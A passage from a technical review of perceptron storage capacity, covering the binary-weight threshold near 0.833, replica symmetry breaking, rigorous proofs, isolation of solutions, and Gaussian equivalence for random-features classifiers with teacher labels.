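With few examples, q is near zero, and each new example halves the number of solutions. As examples are added, the remaining solutions share more of their weights and tend to make the same predictions, so a new example either keeps most of them or removes most of them. Close to the threshold, 87% of the solutions fit an example with z = −1, and only 13% fit one with z = +1. These fractions average 50%, but adding one example of each kind leaves 11% of the solutions, compared with 25% if each example halved the number. The typical factor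 per example falls from 1/2 to about 1/3, so the solutions run out before α reaches 1.

The table gives values calculated from the formula at zero margin.

| Examples per weight | Overlap q of two typical solutions | Typical count, (ln Z)/N | Average count, (ln of average Z)/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.833 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
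| 1.00 | no solutions | no solutions | 0.00 |

With 1,000 weights and 750 examples, a typical training set has roughly 10^38 perfect fits, while the average is about 10^75.

### Where the entropy reaches zero

The number of solutions is a whole number, so its logarithm cannot be negative unless there are no solutions. But the formula gives a negative φ above 0.833 examples per weight. Krauth and Mézard concluded that the solutions disappear where φ reaches zero, and this rule is now called the zero-entropy criterion.

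Real-valued weights need a different criterion because the calculation measures the volume of solutions instead of their number. A volume can be smaller than one, so its logarithm, the entropy, can be negative even when solutions exist. At the real-valued threshold, the solutions come together, q reaches 1, and the entropy goes to minus infinity. With binary weights, q is still 0.56 at the threshold, so two typical solutions differ in about 22% of their weights.

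Gardner and Bernard Derrida had applied the real-valued criterion to binary weights before Krauth and Mézard's work. The overlap in the formula reaches 1 at 4/π, or about 1.27, examples per weight. This exceeds the limit of one example per weight, so it cannot be the threshold. Gardner and Derrida had already shown that replica symmetry must fail.

Krauth and Mézard also gave a rough geometric estimate of the threshold. The solutions of the real-valued problem occupy a fraction of the sphere of weights, and the 2^N binary weight vectors are the corners of a cube on that sphere. If the corners were scattered at random relative to the solution region, the region would lose its last corner when its share of the sphere fell to about 2^(−N), which happens at 0.85 examples per weight. The estimate is slightly off because the shape of the region is not completely random.

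The criterion also works for other discrete weights, such as weights of 0 or 1 and weights with several evenly spaced levels. The abstract of *Capacity of neural networks with discrete synaptic couplings* reports that, for these weights, the best guide to the capacity is the point where the entropy, calculated with replica symmetry, reaches zero.

### Replica symmetry breaking

Replica symmetry means that two solutions drawn at random for the same training set almost always have the same overlap. This is reasonable if the solutions form a single cluster. If they form several, two solutions from one cluster agree on more weights than two from different clusters, so a single number q cannot describe the overlap.

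A calculation with one step of replica symmetry breaking allows two overlaps, one within clusters and one between them. Clusters may also contain smaller clusters, and each further level adds another overlap. Giorgio Parisi found the general scheme, which Zecchina and Perrupato review. Its complete form, full replica symmetry breaking, has infinitely many levels, and a function replaces the single number q.

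For binary weights, Krauth and Mézard found a one-step solution in which the overlap within a cluster is 1, so each cluster is essentially a single setting of the weights. The overlap between clusters is the same q as in the replica-symmetric calculation. The threshold is also the same, because the one-step solution appears exactly where the replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero.

They also studied the problem at a positive temperature, where settings with some errors count too, but less the more errors they make. Above 0.833 examples per weight, lowering the temperature brings the entropy to zero while the temperature is still positive. The system then freezes, meaning that a small number of settings dominate and lowering the temperature further changes nothing. At these ratios, every setting makes at least one error.

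A common check on replica symmetry is whether small departures from it would change the answer. For binary weights, the replica-symmetric solution passes this check until α = 1.015, although its entropy is negative, which is impossible, above α = 0.833. The check does not detect the error because the correct solution is not a small departure from the symmetric one, so a replica-symmetric result can be stable and still wrong.

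Krauth and Mézard did not know whether their solution was exact. They tried a second step of symmetry breaking and found no new solution in the range they examined. Simulations also agreed with the theory. At ten examples per weight, which can be fitted only with a negative margin, the theory predicts a largest margin of −1.508, and simulations gave −1.52 ± 0.02.

For real-valued weights with a negative margin, Malatesta notes that Gardner's formula gives only an upper bound on the threshold. At κ = −0.5, the bound is 4.77 examples per weight. The solutions can split into disconnected pieces before they run out, so finding the exact threshold requires full replica symmetry breaking, as it does for some networks with trained hidden layers.

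Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, derived Gardner's result with the cavity method instead of replicas. This method adds one element to a large system and works out how the rest of the system influences it. Because it never uses a fractional number of replicas, the physical meaning of the symmetry assumption is clearer.

### What mathematicians have proved

For almost thirty years, the best rigorous results were far from 0.833. Gong and Li recount that Kim and Roche (1998) and Talagrand (1999) proved that the threshold lies between two constants, one greater than 0 and the other less than 1.

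Proofs that solutions exist usually use the second-moment method, which relies on the fact that the probability that Z is above zero is at least the square of the average of Z, divided by the average of Z². For the binary classifier this ratio is exponentially small at every density, so the method alone gives no useful bound.

Ding and Sun (2018) repaired this argument in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*. They used approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose output estimates the average of all the solutions. They held this output fixed and counted only weight settings with prescribed overlaps with it, which removes the variation that inflates the average of Z². They proved that for any density below 0.833, the probability of a perfect fit stays above some positive constant as N grows.

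Their proof assumed that a certain function of one variable is negative everywhere except at two points. Numerical integration supported this assumption but did not prove it. Their result held with probability at least a positive constant, which the sharp-threshold theorems of Xu and of Nakajima and Sun raise to nearly 1.

An upper bound is harder to prove because it has to account for every setting of the weights, not just a convenient subset. In *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, Huang (2024) fixed the centre of the solutions first and then drew a training set consistent with it. In this artificial model, the average number of solutions is easy to calculate and is no longer misleading. Huang proved that any event that is sufficiently unlikely in the artificial model is also unlikely for ordinary training sets. It follows that the probability of a perfect fit goes to zero above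 0.833, provided that a certain function of two variables is never positive. The best upper bound without such a condition was 0.847, from Altschuler and Tikhomirov.

*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) proved both remaining conditions using interval arithmetic, in which a computer keeps guaranteed upper and lower limits for every number instead of rounding it. Huang's condition was difficult to check because it covers an infinite plane, and because the function equals zero at its maximum, where more precision cannot show that it is negative. Shmalo changed coordinates to turn the plane into a bounded region. Near the maximum, the proof bounds Huang's function from above with another function that curves downwards along every line leading away from that point. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work.

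The combined theorem covers binary weights, random labels and zero margin. The inputs must be independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Inputs of ±1 with equal probability meet these conditions. As N grows, the largest number of examples that the classifier can fit, divided by N, converges to a constant between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

The threshold is less settled for nonzero margins. Huang's upper bound extends to them only under numerical conditions that depend on the margin, and those conditions have been proved only for zero margin.

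The entropy formulas now also have a rigorous basis. *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* (Chen and Mourrat, 2026) lists recent proofs of exact formulas for both binary and real-valued weights, valid at every constraint density and temperature. These proofs do not take the number of replicas to zero.

### Typical solutions are isolated

Below the threshold there are exponentially many perfect fits, but almost all of them are far from any other. In a classifier with 10,000 weights and 5,000 examples, flipping one weight of a typical perfect fit changes each example's score by about 0.02, up or down at random. The scores have a spread of order 1, so a flip moves about 40 of the 5,000 examples to the wrong side. The chance that it moves none is roughly e^(−40), so with only 10,000 weights to try, there is almost certainly no other perfect fit one flip away.

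Flipping more weights does not lead to another solution at first. The number of ways to choose k weights to flip grows roughly like e^(k·ln(N/k)), while the chance that all the examples stay correctly classified falls like e^(−c·√(kN)) for some constant c. When k is a small fraction of N, the chance falls faster than the number of choices grows, so other solutions appear only when the number of flips reaches some fixed fraction of the weights. According to the replica calculation in Malatesta's review, this fraction grows with α and reaches 0.218 at the threshold, where it equals the typical distance between two solutions.

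Gong and Li proved that this isolation holds at every positive density of examples and for every margin, provided the inputs have independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. Nearly every solution differs from every other solution in more than δN weights, where δ is a positive fraction that depends on the density and the margin. With probability at least 1 − e^(−c·√N), the share of exceptions is at most e^(−c·√N), for some constant c.

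Earlier proofs covered only symmetric models, where the average number of solutions is reliable. Gong and Li avoided the average by making the number of examples random, with a Poisson distribution. The numbers of examples that rule out different groups of settings are then independent. This let them bound the chance that two nearby settings are both solutions without knowing how much Z varies.

In problems of this kind, solutions are not usually isolated at low density. In random satisfiability problems, for example, solutions form separate clusters only once the density of clauses passes a certain positive value. In the binary classifier, solutions are isolated even at 0.01 examples per weight, because every example involves every weight.

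An exponentially small share of solutions do have exponentially many others within distance δN. They belong to dense groups, which are the ones that practical training methods find.

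## A random hidden layer and data with few latent dimensions

A linear classifier has one weight for each input number, so the input dimension determines its size. In a network with a hidden layer, the designer can choose the number of hidden units N independently of the data's latent dimension D. The simplest such model is the random-features classifier, a two-layer network in which training adjusts only the output weights and the first layer keeps its random starting weights. It is still a linear classifier, but it acts on the hidden features instead of the inputs.

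### How the model generates its data

Baldassi and colleagues build every training example in three steps:

1. Draw a latent vector z of D independent standard Gaussian numbers.
2. Compute the teacher's signal s = (t₁z₁ + … + t_D z_D)/√D, where each teacher weight t is +1 or −1, and set the label to the sign of s.
3. Compute N hidden features from z. Feature i is x_i = σ(v_i), where v_i = (F₁ᵢz₁ + … + F_Dᵢ z_D)/√D, F is a D × N matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and σ is a nonlinear activation function.

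All examples share the same F and the same teacher. The student receives the features and labels but not z, and it predicts the sign of (w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N)/√N. Baldassi and colleagues use the sign function as σ and restrict each weight to ±1.

*Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) studies the same data with real-valued weights and gives two interpretations of the equations. In the random-features interpretation, z is the input and F is the untrained first layer of the network. Computer scientists introduced random features to approximate kernel methods with less computation. Random features also describe very wide networks in the "lazy" regime, where the hidden weights barely move during training.

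In the other reading, called the hidden manifold model, x is the input (for instance, the N pixels of a photograph) and z contains the few variables that generated it. F and σ are part of the process that produced the data, and the student is an ordinary linear classifier. The threshold is the same in both readings, but increasing N means widening the network in the first reading and recording more pixels in this one.

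### Three ratios

In the theory, P, N and D grow together at fixed ratios. These ratios are the constraint density P/N, the number of examples per latent dimension P/D, and the width ratio D/N. Any two of them determine the third, because P/N = (P/D) × (D/N).

Take 200 latent dimensions, 600 examples and 300 hidden units. Then P/N = 2, P/D = 3 and D/N = 2/3. The notation varies between papers:

| Ratio | Baldassi and colleagues | Gerace and colleagues | Montanari and colleagues |
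|---|---|---|---|
| P/N | α | α | ψ₂/ψ₁ |
| P/D | α_T | α/γ | ψ₂ |
| D/N | α_D | γ | 1/ψ₁ |

### Why a simple rule can be impossible to fit

A student that received z could copy the teacher's weights and fit any number of examples. The hidden layer can make this impossible. With two latent variables and three sign units, each unit switches from −1 to +1 across a line through the origin of the latent plane, and the three lines make six sectors. All points in one sector have the same three features, so the student must give them the same label. The teacher's boundary is a fourth line, which splits two of the sectors. If the training set contains a point on each side of that line within one sector, the two examples have identical features and opposite labels, and no weights fit both. More hidden units make the sectors narrower, but the teacher's line still crosses two of them.

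With many latent variables, such collisions practically never happen. In 100 dimensions, 300 units divide the space into more than 10⁸⁰ regions, so every example has its own features. The student still cannot express the teacher's rule exactly, because the best linear combination of the features explains only a fraction R² of the variance of s and so misclassifies some examples. As with the partly explained teacher earlier, N weights can correct only a limited number of these errors.

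The nonlinearity is essential here. If σ(v) = v and N is at least D, the features are N linear equations in D unknowns, so a student with real-valued weights can recover s exactly and fit any number of examples.

A random layer can also make fitting easier. In the model of Montanari and colleagues, the labels are noisy, so a linear classifier that receives z directly may be unable to fit the data. The data become separable with a positive margin after passing through the random layer, if N/D is large enough.

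Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, prove a bound on the width needed to fit every labelling that assumes no probability model for the inputs. Suppose the angle between any two of the P inputs is between θ and π − θ. For sign units, rectified linear units (ReLU, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and several other activations, some constant multiple of P/θ random hidden units is enough for the output weights to fit every possible labelling, with high probability. The result also covers arbitrary real-valued targets, which require at least P units, whereas the threshold for random labels is only P/2. The latent dimension affects the required width through θ. In a plane, even P evenly spread directions are only π/P apart, so the guarantee requires a width of order P². Random inputs with many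 latent variables are nearly at right angles to each other, so a width proportional to P is enough.

### Splitting the activation into a line and a remainder

The features are nonlinear functions of z, so the Gaussian formulas for linear classifiers do not apply to them directly. The way around this starts by drawing the best-fitting straight line through σ. When v is a standard Gaussian,

σ(v) = μ₀ + μ₁v + remainder,

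where μ₀ is the average of σ(v) and μ₁ is the average of v·σ(v). The remainder has mean zero and variance μ_*² = E[σ(v)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

For the sign function, μ₀ is zero by symmetry. The product v·sign(v) is |v|, whose average is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so μ₁² = 2/π ≈ 0.637. The square of the sign is always 1, so μ_*² = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363. A unit with v = 0.5 outputs 1, the sum of a linear part of 0.40 and a remainder of 0.60. A unit with v = 2 also outputs 1, but its linear part is 1.60 and its remainder is −0.60.

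The remainder depends only on v, so there is nothing random about it once z and F are known. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that, for a linear student in the large-size limit, one can nevertheless replace it with independent noise:

x_i → μ₀ + μ₁v_i + μ_*η_i,

where every feature of every example has its own standard Gaussian η_i. Each hidden feature then behaves like a noisy linear reading of the latent vector.

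### Why noise can replace the remainder

The remainder of feature i is uncorrelated with v_i by construction. It is also uncorrelated with the teacher's signal s, because s is a multiple of v_i plus a part independent of v_i.

The remainders of different features are correlated with each other, but only very weakly. Let ρ be the correlation between v_i and v_j. Since F is random, ρ is typically about 1/√D in size. For sign units, the average of x_i·x_j is

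(2/π)·arcsin ρ = (2/π)·(ρ + ρ³/6 + …).

The first term comes from the linear parts and the others from the remainders. With D = 200, ρ is about 0.07, and the remainders contribute about 1/1,200 as much as the linear parts.

Many small correlations could still add up, because the student sums over N features. Random correlations of typical size c can change the variance of this sum by a fraction of order c·√N. For the linear parts, this fraction is √(N/D), which doesn't shrink when N and D grow together, so the theory must include those correlations. For the remainders of sign units, the fraction is √N/D^(3/2), which shrinks like 1/D in the same limit.

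The last step uses the central limit theorem. The student's output contains a weighted sum of N remainders, which is close to Gaussian because it has many small, almost independent terms. This requires that the weights not concentrate on a few features or line up too closely with F. Gerace and colleagues state this requirement as a "balance condition": certain sums of products of weights and entries of F must stay of order 1 as N grows.

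After the replacement, and with μ₀ = 0, the student's output is

(μ₁/√D)·(p₁z₁ + … + p_D z_D) + μ_*·noise, with p_k = (F_k1w₁ + … + F_kN w_N)/√N.

The p_k are the student's effective weights on the latent variables. For new inputs, the noise term only adds errors. For a training example, however, the noise takes fixed values that the student can use to fit a label that its effective weights alone would get wrong.

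### Why only two coefficients matter

Calculating the threshold requires the probability that several students all fit the same example. If their outputs and the teacher's signal are jointly Gaussian, their variances and covariances determine this probability. Baldassi and colleagues calculate them when μ₀ = 0. The covariance between the outputs of students a and b is

μ_*²·(average of w_i^a·w_i^b) + μ₁²·(average of p_k^a·p_k^b),

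and the covariance between one student's output and the signal is μ₁ times the average of p_k·t_k. The activation enters these formulas only through μ₁ and μ_*. At zero margin, multiplying all features by a constant changes no predictions, so only the ratio μ₁²/μ_*² matters. The constant μ₀ acts like an intercept, which gives no advantage when the two labels are equally common.

| Activation | μ₁² | μ_*² | μ₁²/μ_*² |
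|---|---|---|---|
| identity, σ(v) = v | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| error function, erf(v) | 0.424 | 0.040 | 10.6 |
| ReLU | 0.250 | 0.091 | 2.75 |
| sign | 0.637 | 0.363 | 1.75 |
| absolute value, \|v\| | 0 | 0.363 | 0 |

The last row allows a check that doesn't rely on Gaussian equivalence. With σ(v) = |v|, the latent vectors z and −z produce the same features, but the teacher gives them opposite labels, so the features contain no information about the label. Cover's count for random labels therefore applies when the weights are real-valued.

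For real-valued weights, the coefficients determine the threshold through the explained share R². Write r = μ₁²/μ_*². The covariances in the later proof of Gaussian equivalence for margins imply that, for a teacher direction unrelated to F,

1 − R² = average of 1/(1 + rλ) over the D eigenvalues λ of the matrix FFᵀ/D.

For large N and D, the distribution of these eigenvalues depends only on D/N. As N/D grows, the student can average a larger number of noisy readings of each latent variable, and R² approaches 1. With ten sign units per latent variable, the unexplained share, 1 − R², is about 6%. R² then determines the threshold, as it does for any teacher that the student can only partly explain.

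In the opposite limit, where D is much larger than P, the labels are effectively random. Baldassi and colleagues show that their equations for binary weights then reduce to those for random labels, for any activation function.

### From conjecture to proof

Mathematicians first proved the equivalence for regression with a squared loss, where the solution has an explicit formula. Montanari and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that it also holds for classification, meaning that the largest margin and the error of the margin-maximising classifier are the same for random features and noisy linear features when P, N and D grow in proportion. Their simulations supported the conjecture, and their formulas for Gaussian features were already accurate with a few hundred weights and examples.

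Gerace and colleagues tested the equivalence with sign units, 200 latent variables and three examples per latent variable. They trained one classifier on the true features and another on the noisy linear ones, and in both cases the training loss and error matched the calculated values. Their formulas depend on F only through the eigenvalues of FFᵀ, so they also cover matrices with orthogonal rows or columns, including non-random ones such as the Hadamard matrix. Simulations with 256 latent variables matched the formulas for these matrices. The data became separable with fewer hidden units when the features were orthogonal than when they were Gaussian.

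These tests were important because Gerace and colleagues started from a theorem that covers only weights chosen independently of the examples. Trained weights depend on the examples, so the researchers had to assume that typical solutions satisfy the balance condition.

*Universality of max-margin classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) proved the 2019 conjecture under some conditions. Earlier proofs compared averages over the training set, but whether a perfect fit exists depends on every example. Let E(κ) be the smallest possible average of the squared shortfalls below a margin κ, for weights of length at most 1. All examples can reach the margin if and only if E(κ) = 0. Earlier methods can show that E(κ) is nearly the same for random and Gaussian features, but E(κ) can be near zero even when a few examples are badly misclassified.

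To rule this out, they proved that the largest margin depends on a fixed fraction of the examples, called support vectors, which lie exactly at the margin. As a result, the largest margin is at least κ − C·√E(κ) for some constant C, so a tiny average shortfall can reduce the margin only slightly. The margin therefore has the same limit for both kinds of features and falls to zero at the same ratio of weights to examples.

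The theorem assumes that σ is twice differentiable with bounded derivatives, and that σ and its second derivative both average to zero for Gaussian inputs. The probability of each label must also change smoothly with the signal. Sign units and a teacher that labels by sign don't meet these assumptions. But a very steep smooth curve does, and it has almost the same μ₁ and μ_* as the sign function, so it would be surprising if the result failed for the sign function. Montanari and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely, and simulations in the 2019 paper had already agreed with it for ReLU units, which the theorem also excludes.

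The proof requires the set of allowed weights to be convex, so it does not cover weights of ±1, and the evidence for this binary model comes from simulations. Baldassi and colleagues used simulated annealing, a random search that tolerates fewer and fewer errors as it proceeds, on systems with 51 to 401 latent variables. When the search found perfect fits, their error on new examples matched the theory. But it found them only in strongly overparameterised systems, and less easily as the systems grew, so the comparison provides little evidence about the region near the threshold.

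### Where the equivalence breaks down

The equivalence depends on P, N and D growing in proportion. Many activations, including ReLU, have a quadratic part, which gives the remainders of two features a correlation of order ρ², or 1/D. The effect of this correlation on a sum over N features is of order √N/D, which vanishes when N grows like D but not when N grows like D². Sign units have no quadratic part, and by the same estimate the correlations between their remainders start to matter only when N grows like D³.

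*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the regime in which P and N both grow like D². One experiment, with ReLU units, 50 latent variables and 1,250 examples, compared two targets for which the Gaussian model makes identical predictions: a polynomial with random coefficients in all the latent variables, and a polynomial in a single direction of z. The predictions were right for the random polynomial, but for the single-direction polynomial they were right only if both the training loss and the measure of test error were quadratic.

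The failure occurs because the fitted function contains a term proportional to G² − 1, where G is the component of z along the teacher's direction. This term has the mean and variance the Gaussian model predicts, but its distribution is skewed. Wen and colleagues repair the model by keeping this term and replacing everything else with Gaussian features, and they prove that the repaired model gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of targets. Whether a perfect fit exists is not a question about a quadratic loss, so the original Gaussian model does not reliably predict the threshold in this regime.

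Structured inputs can cause a similar failure even when everything grows in proportion. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) reports one for classes whose inputs are linear combinations of random factors. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) describes a general mechanism. For a new input x, the output of a trained linear model is approximately x·m plus independent Gaussian noise, where m is the trained weight vector averaged over training sets. The output is therefore Gaussian only if x·m is. If the label is determined by one input feature whose distribution has two separate peaks, training aligns the weights with that feature, and the output's distribution also has two peaks.

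In a simulation with 30 two-peaked inputs and 50 examples, the Gaussian model predicted the error correctly for a squared loss, even though the output was not Gaussian. Its predictions failed when the loss also included an absolute-error term. The theory extends a theorem about Gaussian data to other data by conjecture, so its support comes partly from such simulations.

Once the first layer is trained, F is no longer random. Suppose training made the incoming weights of one sign unit equal to the teacher's. That unit would output the correct label for every input, and the student could fit any number of examples using it alone. Gaussian equivalence would treat the unit as a linear function of s plus noise that makes up 36% of its variance, and would predict a finite threshold. Wen and colleagues cite many numerical studies in which Gaussian models match the behaviour of trained features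 and real data. These models take their means and covariances from the features themselves, because μ₁, μ_* and a random matrix no longer describe a layer that has learned from the labels.

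## How the threshold moves with the ratio of latent dimension to hidden width

With teacher labels, a random-features classifier can fit more examples per weight as D/N, the ratio of latent dimension to hidden width, falls. For sign units and real-valued weights, the threshold is 2.05 examples per weight at D/N = 10, 2.64 at D/N = 1, and 7.49 at D/N = 0.1. With labels assigned by coin flip, the threshold is 2 at all of these ratios.

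A wider layer can fit more examples because it has more weights to adjust and because its features carry more of the teacher's signal, so the best linear rule gets fewer labels wrong. With 200 latent variables, 200 hidden units can fit about 529 examples and 400 hidden units can fit about 1,355. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the capacity by about 2.6, whereas with random labels it would only double it.

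### How much of the signal the hidden layer recovers

For real-valued weights, the hidden layer affects the threshold only through the explained share R². Let x = 1 − R² be the unexplained share, δ = D/N the width ratio, and ν = μ_*²/μ₁² the noise-to-signal ratio of one hidden feature under Gaussian equivalence. The ratio r in the previous section is 1/ν. For sign units, ν = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571.

There is a short way to find x, which counts the recovered variance twice.

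1. Count by latent variable. A random F favours no direction, so the features recover the same share R² of each latent variable. The total is D·(1 − x).
2. Count by hidden unit. Suppose the outputs of all the other units are known. One unit's output is then uncertain for two reasons: the latent variables are still partly unknown, which contributes a variance of μ₁²x, and the unit has its own noise, which contributes μ_*². The fraction that comes from the latent variables is x/(x + ν).
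3. For jointly Gaussian variables, these fractions add up to the total recovered variance, so D·(1 − x) = N·x/(x + ν).

Rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

δx² + (1 − δ + νδ)x − νδ = 0.

Montanari and colleagues write the unexplained share as an average over the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution of the eigenvalues of large random matrices such as FFᵀ. Evaluating this average gives the same equation. The formula for a partly explained teacher then gives the threshold, α_c = π/φ, where the angle φ solves φ·cot φ = R².

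### One ratio worked out in full

Take two sign units per latent variable, so δ = 0.5. The coefficient of x is 1 − 0.5 + 0.285 = 0.785, and the equation becomes

0.5x² + 0.785x − 0.285 = 0.

Its positive root is x = −0.785 + √(0.617 + 0.571) = 0.304. The features therefore recover R² = 0.696 of the signal's variance. Trying values of φ shows that 0.927·cot(0.927) is 0.696, so φ = 0.927 and

α_c = 3.142/0.927 = 3.39.

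With 200 latent variables and 400 hidden units, that is the limit of 1,355 examples given above.

The other rows of the table come from the same calculation, which uses the formulas of Montanari and colleagues with sign units and real-valued weights.

| D/N | Unexplained share x | Threshold α_c (P/N) | P/D at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.938 | 2.05 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.721 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
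| 1 | 0.522 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.304 | 3.39 | 6.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.153 | 4.70 | 18.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.059 | 7.49 | 74.9 |

As the ratio of latent dimension to hidden width falls, the threshold rises slowly at first. Lowering the ratio from ten to one raises the threshold by less than a third, even though the features recover almost half of the signal at a ratio of one. The threshold rises faster below that, because a linear classifier's capacity grows steeply only when few labels contradict the linear rule.

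For sign units, these values assume Gaussian equivalence without proof. Gerace and colleagues calculated the curve for these units with the replica method. They placed the threshold where the loss of logistic regression, with a very small penalty on large weights, drops to zero. Their curve also starts at 2 and rises with the number of examples per latent variable.

### The limits

When D is much larger than N, each unit responds to a different random direction of the latent space, and the N units recover only a small part of it. For sign units, R² is about (2/π)·N/D, and the threshold is about 2 + 0.52·N/D. At D/N = 10 this gives 2.05, the value in the table. As D/N grows, the threshold approaches 2, Cover's value for random labels.

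For a purely linear activation, ν = 0 and the quadratic reduces to x·(δx + 1 − δ) = 0. If N is at least D, x = 0 and there is no threshold. If N is smaller than D, the student has access to only N linear combinations of the D latent variables, so R² equals N/D and the threshold is finite. The threshold is 2.70 when N = D/2.

With an activation that has no linear part, such as the absolute value, the threshold stays at 2 at any width.

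Common activations lie between these extremes. At D/N = 1, the same calculation gives 2.64 for sign units, 2.83 for ReLU and 3.62 for the error function. The order follows the size of ν, and it depends on the teacher being linear in the latent variables, which favors features that stay close to linear. Montanari and colleagues checked that nothing else about the activation matters by repeating a ReLU simulation with a different function that had the same μ₁ and μ_*. The margins and test errors were hardly distinguishable.

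### Many examples per latent variable

When the layer is wide, x is approximately νδ, and the threshold for a nearly complete explanation, 1.81/√x, gives

α_c ≈ 1.81/√(νδ).

For sign units, the threshold number of examples per hidden unit is 2.40·√(N/D), where N is the hidden width and D is the latent dimension. The network can therefore fit at most about 2.40·N^(3/2)/D^(1/2) examples, so in this range doubling the width with D fixed multiplies the capacity by 2.8.

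Researchers usually have a fixed data set and want to know how wide the network must be. Substituting δ = α_c/(P/D) gives α_c³ ≈ (π²/3ν)·(P/D), or, for sign units,

α_c ≈ 1.79·(P/D)^(1/3).

At P/D = 74.9, the approximation gives α_c = 7.56, and the exact value is 7.49. The required width is P/α_c, about 0.56·P^(2/3)·D^(1/3), so eight times as many examples from the same source need only four times as many hidden units. A million examples with 10,000 latent variables need about 121,000 units. With random labels, they would need 500,000.

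The power law holds when P/D is large but stays fixed as the problem grows. It is unreliable when P and N grow in proportion to D². Wen and colleagues find that Gaussian equivalence breaks down in that regime whenever the target has a linear component, as it does when the teacher labels by the sign of s.

### Fixed data or fixed network

Adding examples to a fixed network leaves D/N unchanged, so the features recover the same share of the signal however many examples are added. For real-valued weights, the quadratic therefore gives the threshold directly.

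Changing the width for a fixed data set instead leaves P/D unchanged. Narrowing the network then removes weights and also lowers R², so the threshold width depends on both effects. The universality theorem of Montanari and colleagues gives the boundary as a critical value of N/D for each value of P/D, above which the data are separable with a positive margin.

There is no need to solve for this boundary by trial and error. Each angle φ between 0 and π/2 gives one point on it: R² = φ·cot φ, then P/N = π/φ, and, from the balance of recovered variance,

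D/N = x/((1 − x)(x + ν)), with x = 1 − R².

Dividing P/N by D/N gives P/D, the number of examples per latent variable. When φ = 1.257, for example, R² is 0.41, P/N is 2.50 and D/N is 1.25, so P/D is 2. For a data set with 1,000 latent variables and 2,000 examples, the threshold is therefore 800 real-valued weights.

Very wide networks illustrate what happens far from this boundary. Montanari and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian model, as N/D grows at a fixed P/D, the classifier with the largest margin behaves like a linear classifier in the D latent variables with a *soft margin*. It has one direction θ in the latent space and a separate correction u_i for each training example, and it maximises the smallest value of

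μ₁·y_i·(θ·z_i) + μ_*·u_i,

where θ and the corrections share a fixed budget of length. The linear part of the activation supplies the first term, and the remainder supplies the second. The network can therefore fit examples that no linear rule in the latent variables would fit, by using a small correction for each one. A narrow layer cannot make all these corrections independently of each other, which is why it eventually fails.

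### Binary weights

Baldassi and colleagues calculated the threshold for the same features when each student weight is +1 or −1. A formula based on R² is not enough here, because its derivation uses a change of coordinates in the space of weights, after which the weights are no longer all ±1.

Their calculation instead extends the entropy formula for the ordinary binary classifier. Besides the overlap q between two solutions, it uses three quantities in the latent space: the alignment of a solution's effective weights with the teacher, the length of those weights, and the overlap between two solutions' effective weights. The threshold is again the constraint density at which the replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero.

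Each additional example removes fewer solutions on average when a teacher assigns the labels than when the labels are random, so it takes more examples to remove them all. A random label is equally likely to match or contradict the prediction of most remaining solutions, whereas a teacher's label is more likely to match it because those solutions already tend to agree with the teacher.

When P/D is close to zero, the threshold is 0.833, the value that Krauth and Mézard found for random labels. At P/D = 2 it is about 1.045, which corresponds to a width ratio of 0.52.

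The second value is above one example per weight, which is impossible for binary weights with random labels. With teacher labels, a setting whose effective weights happen to align with the teacher fits an example with probability above 1/2. The average number of solutions, calculated with the covariances in the paper by Baldassi and colleagues, shows how much this can matter:

1. For any fixed setting of the student's weights, the D effective weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers when F is random. Settings that align noticeably with the teacher are therefore exponentially rare.
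2. At P/D = 2, the settings that contribute most to the average are a fraction of about e^(−0.21·D) of the total, and each fits an example with probability 0.66.
3. Multiplying the number of settings, this fraction and the probability of fitting all P examples gives an average that falls below one at P/N ≈ 1.32.

The threshold for binary weights at P/D = 2 is therefore at most 1.32. The true value is lower because, as in the ordinary classifier, rare training sets with very many solutions inflate the average. For large P/D, this bound grows like 1.2·(P/D)^(1/3), so the binary threshold grows no faster than the threshold for real-valued weights, which follows the same power law with a larger constant.

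How much restricting the weights to ±1 lowers the threshold depends on whether we fix the number of examples per latent variable or the number of latent variables per hidden unit. With two examples per latent variable, the threshold is 2.50 for real-valued weights and 1.045 for binary ones, a factor of 2.4, the same as for random labels. A data set of 2,000 examples with 1,000 latent variables therefore needs 800 real-valued weights or about 1,914 binary ones. On the same source, a network with 1,914 hidden units could fit about 6,370 examples with real-valued weights but only 2,000 with binary ones. The factor at equal width is larger, 3.2, because the extra examples give the student with real-valued weights more information about the same teacher.

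### The phase diagram for binary weights

Baldassi and colleagues summarise their results in a plot of P/N against P/D. The satisfiability boundary starts at P/N = 0.833 on the left and rises with P/D, passing through 1.045 at P/D = 2.

Above the boundary, no setting of the weights fits the whole training set, so a better training method cannot help. Making a perfect fit possible requires a wider network, fewer examples or data from a simpler source.

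Just below the boundary, perfect fits exist, but known efficient methods do not find them. This region extends down to a second, lower line. The gap between the two lines arises from how the solutions are arranged.

Below the second line, some solutions lie in large, dense groups that efficient methods can reach. Widening the network moves a data set towards this region.

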